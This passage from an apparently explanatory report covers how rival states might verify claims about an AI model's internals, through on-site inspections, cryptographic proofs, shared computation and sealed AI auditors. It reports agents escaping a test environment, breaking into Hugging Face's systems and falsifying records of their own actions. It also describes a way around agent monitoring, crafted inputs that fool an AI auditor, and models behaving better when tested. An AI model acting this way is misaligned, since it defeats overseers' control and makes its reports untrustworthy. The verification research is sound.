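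1. The two states agree on the model's hash, the analysis program, the three sets of transcripts and the form of the result. The inspectors then make a short preparatory visit. The British and Norwegian teams did this six months ahead and still had to negotiate many details once the inspection began.
2. On the day, the host checks the inspectors' identities, takes their phones and watches, and searches them with a metal detector. It gives them clothes, pens and numbered notepads, and escorts stay with them throughout.
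3. The inspectors bring their 20,500 transcripts on an encrypted disc, having already published its hash. The transcripts come to about 82 MB of text, which fits on a single CD.
4. The inspectors search the room for hidden cables and computers, then choose at random which of several identical machines will run the test.
5. The host's staff load the weights. The program checks them against the host's commitment. An inspector then enters the key to the disc.
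6. The program applies the probe at layer 60, which should take about four hours. The host's staff operate the machine and the inspectors supervise, as in the 2009 exercise.
7. At an agreed time, a small display shows three counts. If the claim is right, they should be close to 988 flags among the test transcripts, 500 among the ordinary ones and 400 among the known cases, which gives a corrected rate of 6.5%.
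8. The host reads the inspectors' notes before they leave the secure area. Both states sign a record of the hashes, the machine used, the counts, any failed runs and any objections. They then watch the host's staff destroy the disc and the machine's storage, or put everything under joint seals if either state wants a second run.

Since only three numbers can leave, the host has little reason to read the transcripts beforehand, and the inspecting state can keep them secret. The inspectors also need an office outside the secure area, like the one in the exercise, where they can use their own computers to check the arithmetic and write their report.

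### A machine that both sides have to trust

The weakest point in this procedure is the machine. If the host supplies it, hidden code could falsify the counts, just as a dishonest host could with remote access. If the inspecting state supplies it, a hidden component could store or transmit the weights. Physics World describes the same problem in warhead inspections. An inspector could use the measuring device to steal secret data, and the weapon's owner could rig the device so that a harmless object passed as a warhead.

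Arms-control specialists distinguish certification, the host's check that equipment cannot carry secrets out, from authentication, the inspectors' check that nobody has altered it to give a false result. The two conflict because anyone left alone with the equipment long enough to check it also has time to tamper with it.

The usual solution for warheads is an information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and shows only whether the object passed. Britain and Norway designed one together, and each built a copy. A detector recorded the gamma rays from a sealed container, and a program compared them with those expected from the declared material. The device showed a green light for a match and a red light otherwise, then deleted the measurements. It correctly showed green all four times inspectors used it in an exercise.

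In the running example, the program and its display form an information barrier that releases 37 bits instead of one. The two states could replace the counts with a single light that turns green if the corrected rate is within the pass mark. The host would reveal less, but the inspectors would lose their best evidence of a fault. With the three counts, for instance, they could see that the probe had caught only half of the known cases.

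Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex, and so harder to certify and authenticate. The British–Norwegian device ran on a battery and used standard components so that inspectors could examine it easily, whereas two AI servers contain sixteen AI chips with billions of transistors each. The 2009 exercise didn't test whether inspectors could spot a rigged device, because the host supplied all the equipment in the secure area and nobody authenticated it.

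Inspectors can examine the equipment without handling the machine that runs the test. The host supplies several identical machines, and the inspectors randomly pick one for the test and another to take home and pull apart. They have to choose before anyone loads the weights, because the host would not let a machine that had held the weights leave.

Suppose the host brings *N* machines and has altered *k* of them. It gets away with this if the machine in use is altered and the one the inspectors examine is not, which has probability

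*k/N × (N − k)/(N − 1)*.

With two machines, one of them altered, the host's chance of success is 50%. With ten machines, it is at most 28%, which the host reaches by altering five. If the inspectors examine all nine machines they don't use, rather than just one, they are certain to catch a host that has altered more than one. The host can then alter only one machine, and its chance of success falls to 10%. These figures assume that an examination always finds the alteration, which is doubtful for a small change inside a chip. Ten machines would also require twenty servers, because each machine needs two to run the model.

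The British–Norwegian device allowed a cheaper version of this. Before a measurement, the inspectors could pick any module for the host to replace, then examine the one removed. Even after use, they could have examined every module except the one that processed the data.

A third solution is to design the equipment together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends devices that are as simple as possible, with open designs that both sides have vetted and perhaps developed jointly. The host could scan every device, take a random sample apart and oversee the manufacturing. For complex computers, the same study suggests that the inspecting state supply and guard the machines, while the host guards the room around them, blocks any wires or radio signals, and searches everyone who leaves. This arrangement resembles the sealed room in MIRI's design, and it looks more practical for AI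 than vetting every chip because the host can rely on the room's security without having to trust the machines.

Joint work is much easier between allies. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) credits the depth of American and British warhead research to a 1958 agreement that lets the two countries exchange classified nuclear information. The United States and China have no such agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that even in an exercise between allies in 2010 and 2011, confidence in the process could easily be disrupted.

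### Comparing warheads without recording their design

Another approach is to avoid recording the secret at all. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to do this with neutrons. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a test item matches a reference warhead.

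Neutrons pass through each item and leave bubbles in an array of detectors behind it. The pattern of bubbles would normally reveal the warhead's design. Glaser and Goldston (2015) describe how the host prevents this by secretly preloading the detectors with a "negative" of the expected pattern. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 3,200 bubbles to one detector. The host preloads that detector with 1,800 and chooses the other preloads so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to 5,000. The inspector then learns nothing about the design from a genuine item. If the host has removed some material, more neutrons get through. If they add 3,500 bubbles to the first detector, its total is 5,300. Random variation in the count is only about 70, so the inspector would notice.

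The host could try to cheat by preparing one array to match the real warhead and another to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which array goes behind which item. The cheat works only if the inspector happens to choose the arrangement the host planned for, which has a probability of one half. After *n* rounds, the chance of catching the host is

*1 − (1/2)^n*.

Glaser and Goldston put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. The 2014 paper's calculations suggest that the method can reliably detect missing material without revealing any information about the design. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) proposes a related scheme in which a physical process acts as a hash, without electronics or software.

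Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) explain that these methods adapt proofs computer scientists first developed for digital use. They solve a problem that AI inspectors don't have, though, because a hash already shows whether two sets of weights are identical.

Other parts of the inspection are harder for an AI model than for a warhead. A warhead has a physical signature that its owner can't change without rebuilding it, but a host can change a model's weights with a few hours of retraining. A warhead is also in only one place at a time, so the inspectors in the 2009 exercise could follow the bomb from room to room and seal its containers. They covered each seal with glue containing glitter and compared photographs of the random pattern to make sure nobody had replaced the seal. A seal on a server can show that nobody opened it, but it can't rule out that the host copied the weights beforehand.

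The bubble detectors also avoid electronics, whereas the probe needs activations from a trillion-weight model, and no known physical process could replace the computer that produces them. The principle of random choice does carry over, and inspectors can apply it to machines, transcripts and recorded traffic.

The UK-Norway Initiative found that none of its measures could confirm that the object was the type of bomb the host had declared, which the two governments call the "initialisation problem". Matching a test item to a reference item doesn't help if the reference item is a fake. AI inspections have the same weakness, because a host can commit to a set of weights, pass the inspection with them and use another model for its real work.

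### What AI companies have tried

The nearest thing to such visits in AI is an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) recommends that AI companies begin hosting them now. It also recommends that evaluators examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors and restricts its own AI agents and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intended.

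The proposal would give evaluators access to systems, staff and documents. Being on site makes it easier to follow up on unexpected findings and to compare the documents with what employees do. It also reduces some security risks, because the company doesn't have to send credentials or activations over the internet.

Two assessments had taken place by then. In March 2026, one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of its system for monitoring agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting could let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring, a flaw METR called "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another bug left subordinate agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

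In July and August, METR and the safety group Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their visit grew from two days to six. The evaluators used AI agents to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts, which cost roughly $400,000. They could not query the model involved, and the transcripts were missing about 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation. In about 7% of the transcripts the evaluators reviewed, those agents had falsified the record of their own actions.

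These visits show that a few outsiders can find serious faults in a short time, but also how much they depend on the company's records. An inspecting state that relied on those transcripts might have blamed the host for false entries that the AI agents had made. Neither visit included an attempt to reproduce an interpretability finding, although the proposal would give evaluators full access to a model's internals when they assess its alignment.

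The knowledge that made the Anthropic visit useful would be dangerous for a rival to have. A friendly evaluator who finds a way around a company's monitoring will report it, but a rival's inspector could keep it secret for use in an attack. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may overhear conversations or see systems outside their remit. Their remedies include separate workspaces, confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. The agreements and the waiting period would do little between states, because the inspectors already work for the rival.

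| Matter | Recommendation for companies | What rival states would probably accept |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of employees who do comparable work | One program in one room |
| New questions | The company agrees unless it has a specific reason to refuse | A few spare runs, agreed in advance |
| Duration | Continuous | A short visit for each version of the model |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least every three months, with limited redactions | A short signed record with each state's objections |
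| Unresolved concerns | The company's board, and eventually a government | Talks between the two governments |

Spare runs would let the inspectors investigate an odd result without a new agreement. Ten spare runs would release at most another 370 bits, a small disclosure for the host if the program can send out only the three counts.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors can also learn from the host's employees, who may know whether the model shown to inspectors differs from the one in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. According to the paper, the personnel-based layers are the easiest to introduce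 quickly because they need little new technology, but their reliability is unclear.

In the running example, inspectors might interview an engineer about which layer the host's own team reads, or whether anyone has retrained the model since the host published its hash. If employees are lying, their stories may conflict. The two states would have to agree on the topics in advance so that inspectors couldn't use the questions to collect trade secrets. The study mentions that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but because governments could abuse them, it doesn't recommend developing them.

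Whistleblowing requires a safe way to report. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, warn that a state could physically or digitally block employees from contacting the other side. They suggest regular meetings in person. The six-layer study works out the details:

- The host sends all the relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspecting state guards. Every visit lasts the same time, so a long conversation doesn't give anyone away.
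- Each employee reads the parts of the host's declaration that concern their work, on a computer that both states supervise. Neither state's representative can see the screen.
- The inspecting state takes a hash of the declaration to confirm that it is the same one the host submitted elsewhere.
- The employee can then report a discrepancy in private. The inspecting state might offer asylum, or a reward that it pays only after confirming the allegation.

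The more people take part in a deception, the more likely one of them is to reveal it. If each person has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 64% with 50 people but only 10% with five. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 had 287 named contributors and Google's Gemini had 1,254, according to the study. But a small team could retrain a finished model to lower a probe's score, and a government could choose people it trusted and watch them closely. Automation will probably also reduce the number of potential witnesses, according to the study.

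Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the host's cooperation, and their sources may tell the inspectors where to look or what to ask. But a government may not be able to share its evidence without exposing the source. The six-layer study also focuses on AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months, whereas fewer people would need to know about a secret copy of the running example's model on two servers.

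### What a visit gives away

Even if the machine releases only 37 bits, the inspectors will remember what they see inside a working data centre. They could learn its location, layout and security routines, and estimate its size from the rows of servers and cooling equipment. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that monitoring could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national-security work and how a laboratory organises its research.

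The host can avoid much of this by holding the test in a separate building. Nuclear inspectors usually have to visit the facility itself, but a trillion-weight model fits on a portable drive, so the host can bring it to the inspectors. But the inspectors then learn nothing about the computers that normally run the model.

The length of the run also leaks information. If the inspectors know which chips were used, it indicates how much computing each token requires, and from that they could estimate how many of the trillion weights the model uses at once. The host can hide this by always releasing the counts after a fixed time, say twelve hours.

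The inspectors will also meet some of the host's staff and see who answers the hard questions. An expert could learn from a remark about a failed run how the host divides the model between chips. Harmless answers may become sensitive when combined, so the UK-Norway Initiative suggests that a host collect all the inspectors' requests before finally approving any. It also advises having enough escorts. In the 2009 exercise, the inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff, and some had the chance to take unsupervised measurements.

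The inspecting state also reveals information. The host learns the names, faces and careers of inspectors who may work for an intelligence service, and learns from their questions what worries their government.

States have accepted serious exposure before. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the two countries inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. This suggests starting with an older model whose loss would do the host little harm.

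Daley is less optimistic about AI. A host that fears spying will restrict access, leaving more doubt about the result. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Baker's examples show that states can sometimes break this cycle, but they involved objects that inspectors could count.

### Other sites and later versions

A visit covers one model in one place on one day, so it can miss models the state has not declared. Baker reports that the international nuclear inspection system originally focused on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the system afterwards. Uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Copies of a model have neither property,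 so a search for undeclared models would depend even more on intelligence and informants.

Surprise visits could help show what the host does on an ordinary day. In early 1963, Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and Moscow offered three, as Daley recounts. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. If a host used an undeclared model on 10% of days, three random visits would have a 27% chance of including one of those days, and seven would have a 52% chance. Even on those days, the host could replace the model while the inspectors were going through security.

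Retraining is a more routine problem. It changes the hash, and the signed record doesn't cover the new weights. If the host released a new version every month, the inspecting state would need twelve visits a year to keep its results current. It would also have to remeasure the probe's error rates each time, because retraining can change how the model represents a test even if its replies stay the same.

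## Cryptographic proofs and jointly trusted AI auditors

A host could avoid some of these repeat visits by sending a zero-knowledge proof instead. The proof would show that the weights behind the host's published commitment give a certain probe score on a certain transcript, without revealing anything else about the weights. The inspecting state would check the proof on its own computer, so it wouldn't have to trust the host's chips, software or staff.

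### Proving one probe score

Suppose both states know the transcript, the probe (*w* and *b*) and the threshold *t*. The host wants to prove that the committed weights, run on this transcript, produce an activation *h* at layer 60 for which *w·h + b > t*. It would go about it as follows:

1. **Commitment.** The host commits to the weights in a form that lets it prove facts about individual values later. A plain hash of the file would be awkward, because the host would have to prove the whole hash calculation as well.
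2. **Forward pass.** The host runs the transcript through the first 60 layers in whole-number arithmetic and keeps every intermediate number.
3. **Constraints.** It writes each step as an equation that those numbers must satisfy. Multiplication and addition, which make up most of the model, become equations directly. Other steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, need a lookup table. As *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) explains, the host shows that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.
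4. **Dot product.** One more equation, *s = w·h + b*, gives the score.
5. **Threshold.** With whole numbers, *s* is above *t* exactly when *s − t − 1* is zero or more. The host proves this by writing the difference in binary, *s − t − 1 = x₀ + 2x₁ + 4x₂ + …*, where every digit satisfies *x(x − 1) = 0*. Only 0 and 1 do.
6. **Proof.** The host compresses the evidence that all the equations hold into one file.
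7. **Check.** The inspecting state runs a short program on the file and the public commitment, and the program accepts or rejects.

The two-number probe from earlier, with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −2.5, gave the activation (2.5, 1) a score of 1.5. Doubling the activation and *b* makes every value a whole number, and the score becomes 2×5 − 2 − 5 = 3. If the threshold is 0, the host has to write 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 in binary, which is 10.

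These systems do arithmetic modulo a large prime *p*, so numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A score difference of −1 becomes *p* − 1, which a carelessly designed proof would accept as a very high score. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses *p* = 2,130,706,433 and attaches limits to every equation so that no true value can wrap. The probe in the running example would fit, because with 8-bit coefficients and activations, its 16,384 products add up to at most 268 million. Limiting the result to 30 binary digits would exclude the wrapped negatives.

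Compression relies on random checks. Suppose the host claims that multiplying matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. A checker can pick a random list of numbers *r* and compare *A(Br)* with *Cr*, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. If any entry of *C* is wrong, the two results match with probability at most 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of values each entry of *r* can take. Sable draws such random numbers from about 2^124 values. A technique called sumcheck extends the idea so that the checker never has to see the matrices.

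Nobody appears to have published a proof of a probe score. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes fairly close, proving that committed weights give a claimed number on public test text. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's computation one layer at a time and commits to the activations between layers, where a probe could naturally attach. Adding a probe to any of these systems should require little extra computation, because a very large model takes tens of trillions of multiplications to process a 1,000-token transcript and the probe adds 16,384.

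### How fast the proofs have become

zkLLM showed in 2024 that such proofs could cover a language model with 13 billion weights. In the same year ZkAudit let a model's owner prove facts about its weights and training data while keeping both secret, and other researchers demonstrated proofs of a model's score on a whole evaluation.

Cryptographic proofs were slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues quote 986 seconds for zkLLM to commit to a 13-billion-weight model and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass. They also repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every new token, but a probe on a fixed transcript needs only one pass over the text.

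In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster system built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Its test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve takes about nine seconds.

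| System | Weights | Text proved | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass | 803 s | Yes |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 s | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion (17 billion active) | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware, and published times don't always hold on other hardware. When *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) re-ran zkLLM's public code on another graphics card, with made-up weights, the proof took about 25.5 minutes for 32 layers, nearly twice the 803 seconds zkLLM's developers had reported for the 13-billion-weight model. The same paper lists proving times of 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for published systems. FlashProve is faster than all of these at 0.009 seconds per token, but it still takes 70 to 95 times the computing time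 of running the model.

Sable's last column is important here. According to Solberg, using its proofs on a closed model would reveal the model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, and the running example needs 20,500.

### What 10,000 transcripts would cost

The 10,000 test transcripts contain 10 million tokens. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, FlashProve runs at about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip. At that speed, proving all the transcripts for Maverick would take about 25 hours on one chip.

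The invented model has a trillion weights, and the time needed depends mostly on how many it uses for each token. If it used 50 billion and the time grew in proportion, the job would take 74 hours on one chip. If it used all of them, the job would take about two months, or four days on 16 chips. Stopping at layer 60 would cut the work by 40%, while including the 10,500 calibration transcripts would roughly double it. Money is hardly a constraint. At Sable's rate of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, the 10,000 transcripts would cost $156 on a 32-billion-weight model, and even fifty times that would probably be less than the cost of an inspection visit.

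Checking the proofs also takes little compute. One processor thread can check a proof in about 21 seconds, so 24 threads running in parallel could check 10,000 in under two and a half hours.

The size of the proofs is a bigger problem. At 18.78 MB each, 10,000 of them come to 188 GB, nearly a fifth the size of the weights. Sending them would take about 70 days under the speed limit of 250,000 bits per second considered earlier. If the host raised the limit, it would be relying on the mathematics and its own software to ensure that the proofs contained nothing useful to the rival. The host should write that software, or at least review it thoroughly, because a prover supplied by the rival could encode the weights in numbers that are supposed to be random. The inspecting state can accept any prover, because it has to trust only its own checking program. The two states therefore don't have to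 trust the same software, which is the method's main advantage over a machine that both sides share.

The host sees the transcripts and each result before it sends anything, as with remote access. The agreement should therefore count a missing proof as a failed test, and the inspecting state should assume the host will train its next model on the transcripts.

### The rounded model

Models normally run on floating-point numbers, but the proof systems use whole numbers, so the host proves something about a rounded copy of its model. According to Solberg, the most likely next token in FlashProve's copy differed from the 16-bit original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. For Sable, the figure was 13.7%. Rounding had much less effect on general ability. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge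 and school mathematics.

Fixed transcripts remove the worst of this problem, as they do for ordinary rounding differences, but some scores will still cross the threshold. If rounding raised the false positive rate from 5% to 6% and nobody noticed, the probe would flag 10.8% of transcripts instead of 9.9%. The corrected rate would then be 7.7% instead of 6.5%, which uses up more than half of the margin in the pass mark. The two states should therefore remeasure the error rates on the rounded copy, with proofs for the ordinary transcripts and the known cases as well.

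Rounding the weights more coarsely wouldn't make the proofs much faster to generate. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that, for small GPT-2 models, text length affected proving time much more than weight precision did.

Using a rounded copy also makes it uncertain again which model the host has tested. The host could resolve this by serving the rounded model to its users, though this would reduce quality somewhat. Otherwise, it has to show that an agreed conversion produced the copy from the deployed weights, and Sable's proofs don't cover that step.

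Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to using rounded copies and proposes proofs about the model as it really runs. The host commits to a record of the computation, and the proof covers a random sample of steps, each of which must be correct to within normal rounding. At the default settings, a host can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song designed the system to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, and lists small tampering with the output among the things it won't catch. A host that wanted to hide a signal would tamper in exactly this way, because a tiny change along *w* is enough to remove a flag, as the arithmetic of remote access showed. Lowering the limit on how much can be skipped or replaced from a half to a tenth raises the number of sampled steps from 315 to 2,073, and a tenth is still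 far too loose.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another sampling method, whose checker takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM on the same model. But each proof contains some of the model's weights, so a host could not use the method for a closed model.

### Fixed tests and open questions

A proof suits an inspecting state that already knows what it wants to check. Once the host has proved the forward pass, extra probes take almost no extra compute. The host could also prove that it had derived a new probe from the inspecting state's examples. With 16 pairs of prompts, it would add up the activations for the test prompts and subtract the sum for the ordinary ones, which gives 16 times *w* without any division. It could then apply this probe and prove what it flagged without revealing the coefficients.

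Exploration is much harder. As under a strict egress rule, a researcher whose probe fails can't look at the activations to find out why. The researcher also has to turn each new idea into an exact statement that the host agrees to prove, which reveals the idea to the host. Findings about features are harder still, because the host would have to prove that it correctly trained a dictionary on tens of millions of tokens.

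In principle, a proof should be able to cover steering. Adding *αv* to an activation adds one more equation to the proof, which then continues through the remaining layers to the reply. The proof would also have to cover the random choice of each token. Sable's does, but according to Solberg, FlashProve's does not.

### Calculating with both sides' secrets

Secure multi-party computation would hide the inspecting state's material as well. Each side splits each of its secret numbers into two random-looking parts and gives one part to the other side. To share the number 7 modulo 100, for example, one computer might hold 52 and the other 55. Neither computer can work out the number from its own part, but the parts add up to 107, and keeping only the last two digits gives 7. The computers can add shared numbers separately, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and running a language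 model consists mostly of multiplications. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that the method adds significant overhead, much of it from this communication.

A related method, fully homomorphic encryption, lets one computer work on data it can't read, without all the messages between computers. Belfort's service for running Llama 3.1 8B this way accepts prompts of up to 128 tokens and handles at most 513 tokens in total, according to the company's *Current limitations*. The transcripts in the running example have 1,000 tokens, and its model is 125 times larger than Llama 3.1 8B.

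A compromise that needs less computation is to use multi-party computation only for the last step. The host would run the model normally and enter *h*, the inspecting state would enter its secret *w*, and the two computers would release only the flag. This takes 16,384 shared multiplications and a comparison, which is easily manageable. The host would still see the transcripts, and it would have to prove that its *h* came from the committed weights.

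### A valid proof of the wrong claim

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* distinguishes what a person intends from the program meant to carry it out. Cryptography can guarantee that an output came from a given program and input, but not that the program captures the intention. In the running example, the host could prove beyond reasonable doubt that 988 of 10,000 transcripts score above the threshold. The proof would be just as valid if the probe, like the one described earlier, responded to multiple-choice formatting.

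Like a commitment, the proof does not show which model served the public that day. Song likewise notes that his own system's proofs show that the provider has a suitable record of the computation, but not which chip produced the reply.

The software may also differ from the system that was proved secure. FlashProve's developers proved its main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow checking program in Lean that agreed with the fast one on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system. Someone also has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they express the intended security properties. Each government would want its own experts to do this, and the inspecting state would probably write its own checker.

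### An AI auditor in a sealed box

Many useful questions are too imprecise to write as equations. An inspecting state might want to know why the probe flags so many short stories, or whether the host's training records show an attempt to lower the probe's score. A neutral expert could read the private material and give a short answer, but two rivals might never agree on the expert. The Trusted Capable Model Environments proposal would give this job to an AI model with strict limits on its inputs and outputs. The model keeps no memory between tasks, so unlike a human expert, it can forget the secrets it reads.

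Auditor in a Box, a prototype released in July 2026, shows how this might work. An open model runs inside a secure enclave. The two parties first agree on and sign a plan that lists the inputs, each instruction to the model, each piece of ordinary code and the permitted outputs. They then send their encrypted data to the enclave. In the developers' example, one step checks that the questions stay within an agreed policy, a second puts them to the model (Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights), and further steps remove personal details from the answer. The last step can be simple code that releases a single bit, so even a model that misbehaves completely can leak only one bit per run.

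The prototype runs such plans from start to finish on commercial enclave hardware, and it has a public demonstration. It has processed text such as chat logs, but there is no published case of it examining another model's activations. In the running example, the plan might let the auditor read the flagged transcripts, fit a few probes at other layers, and choose one of four agreed explanations, which would make its answer two bits long. The auditor could then do some of the exploration that a fixed test rules out, without the inspecting state ever seeing an activation.

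The box is vulnerable to all the physical attacks on enclaves, so rivals would need to keep it in a guarded room. Because the auditor is an open model, both states can study it, but each can also practise deceiving it. The host could test thousands of sentences on its own copy until it found one that reliably made the auditor answer "no problem", then put that sentence in a training log. The developers propose a detector for such tricks and an appeal for any party the auditor wrongly accuses. A public record lists every appeal and rejected query, so others can see if a party keeps trying small variations.

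The prototype's developers assume that the parties would be embarrassed to be caught cheating, and these defences suit that case. MIRI's design instead assumes that a state will cheat whenever it expects to succeed, and a state that practises privately beforehand may need only one attempt in the box.

The two states could make deception harder by asking five models from different countries and accepting the majority's answer. If a trick had an independent 10% chance of fooling each model, it would fool at least three of the five only 0.9% of the time. But a trick that works on one language model often works on others, so the true figure would be higher. The panel would also reduce the danger from a hidden trigger in any one model, which neither state could rule out by inspecting that model's weights.

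The choice of models would also be political. The United States would be unlikely to accept an auditor built on Qwen because Anthropic found a feature in that model for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and China could object to Llama on similar grounds. Each state could bring its own auditor and accept an answer only if both auditors agreed. If they disagreed, human officials would have to resolve the dispute without being allowed to see the evidence.

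## What a match or a mismatch shows

Whichever arrangement the two states choose, the inspecting state gets a few numbers. In the running example, these are three counts and a corrected rate. The rate matches the host's claim if it falls between 4.5% and 8.5%. Both a match and a mismatch have several possible explanations, and each government will be tempted to pick the one that suits it.

### Tracing a mismatch

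Many mismatches will probably have ordinary causes. It makes sense to check for those first, because the checks take little effort and an accusation of cheating is hard to take back. A sensible order is to check the settings first, then the data, the numerical precision, the model itself, the returned numbers and finally the original finding.

It is easy to choose a wrong setting, such as reading layer 61 instead of layer 60, or the last token of the reply instead of the last token before the reply, and the program will still produce plausible scores. To catch such mistakes, both states can run the program on an open model beforehand and compare results. The host can also publish its scores for 20 harmless reference transcripts along with its claim. If the program produces the same 20 scores during the test, the settings, precision and model are probably right. These checks don't rule out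 cheating, because a host that controls the machine already knows the right scores.

The counts also provide clues. The table shows five invented outcomes.

| Flags in 10,000 test transcripts | Flags in 10,000 ordinary transcripts | Flags in 500 known cases | Corrected rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 988 | 500 | 400 | 6.5% | The claim is right |
| 1,200 | 700 | 420 | 6.5% | The threshold was slightly too low |
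| 800 | 800 | 40 | None | The program read the wrong layer or token |
| 988 | 500 | 212 | 13.0% | Half the known cases have the wrong label |
| 620 | 500 | 400 | 1.6% | Different transcripts, a false return or a false claim |

The low threshold does no harm because the correction allows for the measured error rates, which rise with the number of flags. In the third row, the probe flags 8% of everything, so the formula divides by zero and gives no result. The fourth row is more dangerous because its result looks real. If 250 of the known cases are actually ordinary transcripts, the probe catches 200 of the 250 real cases and wrongly flags about 12 of the others. This makes the probe seem about half as sensitive as it is, which roughly doubles the corrected rate.

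Hashes of the transcript files can show whether the states used the same data, but not whether the labels are right. If 100 of the test transcripts have scores close enough to the threshold for rounding to matter, rounding can shift the corrected rate by at most 1% / 75%, or about 1.3 percentage points. A fall from 6.5% to 1.6% would require 368 such transcripts. A mismatch that large needs another explanation, such as the host having retrained or compressed the model since making its claim, which the commitment should reveal.

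If everything matches up to this point, the counts in the last row have two possible explanations. The host may have changed the result, as it can with remote access, or the original claim may be wrong. Only a re-run on a machine that the host can't alter will show which is right. If the claim is wrong, the host may still have reported it honestly. If it originally used only 200 transcripts, the sampling error was about 5.5 points either way, so it could have measured 6.5% when the true rate was close to 1%.

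The states should also agree beforehand how many re-runs to allow. If a false claim has a 5% chance of passing on each fresh set of transcripts, a host allowed up to ten re-runs after a first failure has a 43% chance of passing at least once. Both states should run the same checks after a match as after a mismatch. If they look for errors only when one side dislikes the result, they will mostly find errors whose correction favours that side.

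### When the numbers match

A match leaves two separate questions: whether the test really reproduced the number, and whether the number means what the host says it means.

How strongly a match supports the host's claim depends partly on how easily a false claim could have passed. Suppose the host invented its figure, and any true rate from 0% to 20% is equally likely. The true rate would then fall within the pass mark about 20% of the time, whereas a correct claim would almost always pass. A match is therefore about five times as likely if the claim is correct as if the host made it up. A narrower pass mark would make a match more convincing, but the test would need more transcripts to keep correct claims from failing.

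Establishing what the probe detects is harder. It could give the expected counts without detecting test awareness, for instance by responding to placeholder names that appear only in the known cases, and re-running the test would not reveal this.

The host might mean that the activations contain information about whether the text looks like a test, that the model has registered that it is being tested, or that the model behaves better because of this. The counts are compatible with all three, but a government is likely to worry most about the last.

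### Do readings of a model's internals predict its behaviour?

Researchers who understand why a model does something should be able to predict when it will stop. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests interpretability tools this way. Its automated system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to a prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a function's misleading parameter names apparently caused a Gemma model to make a coding error. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

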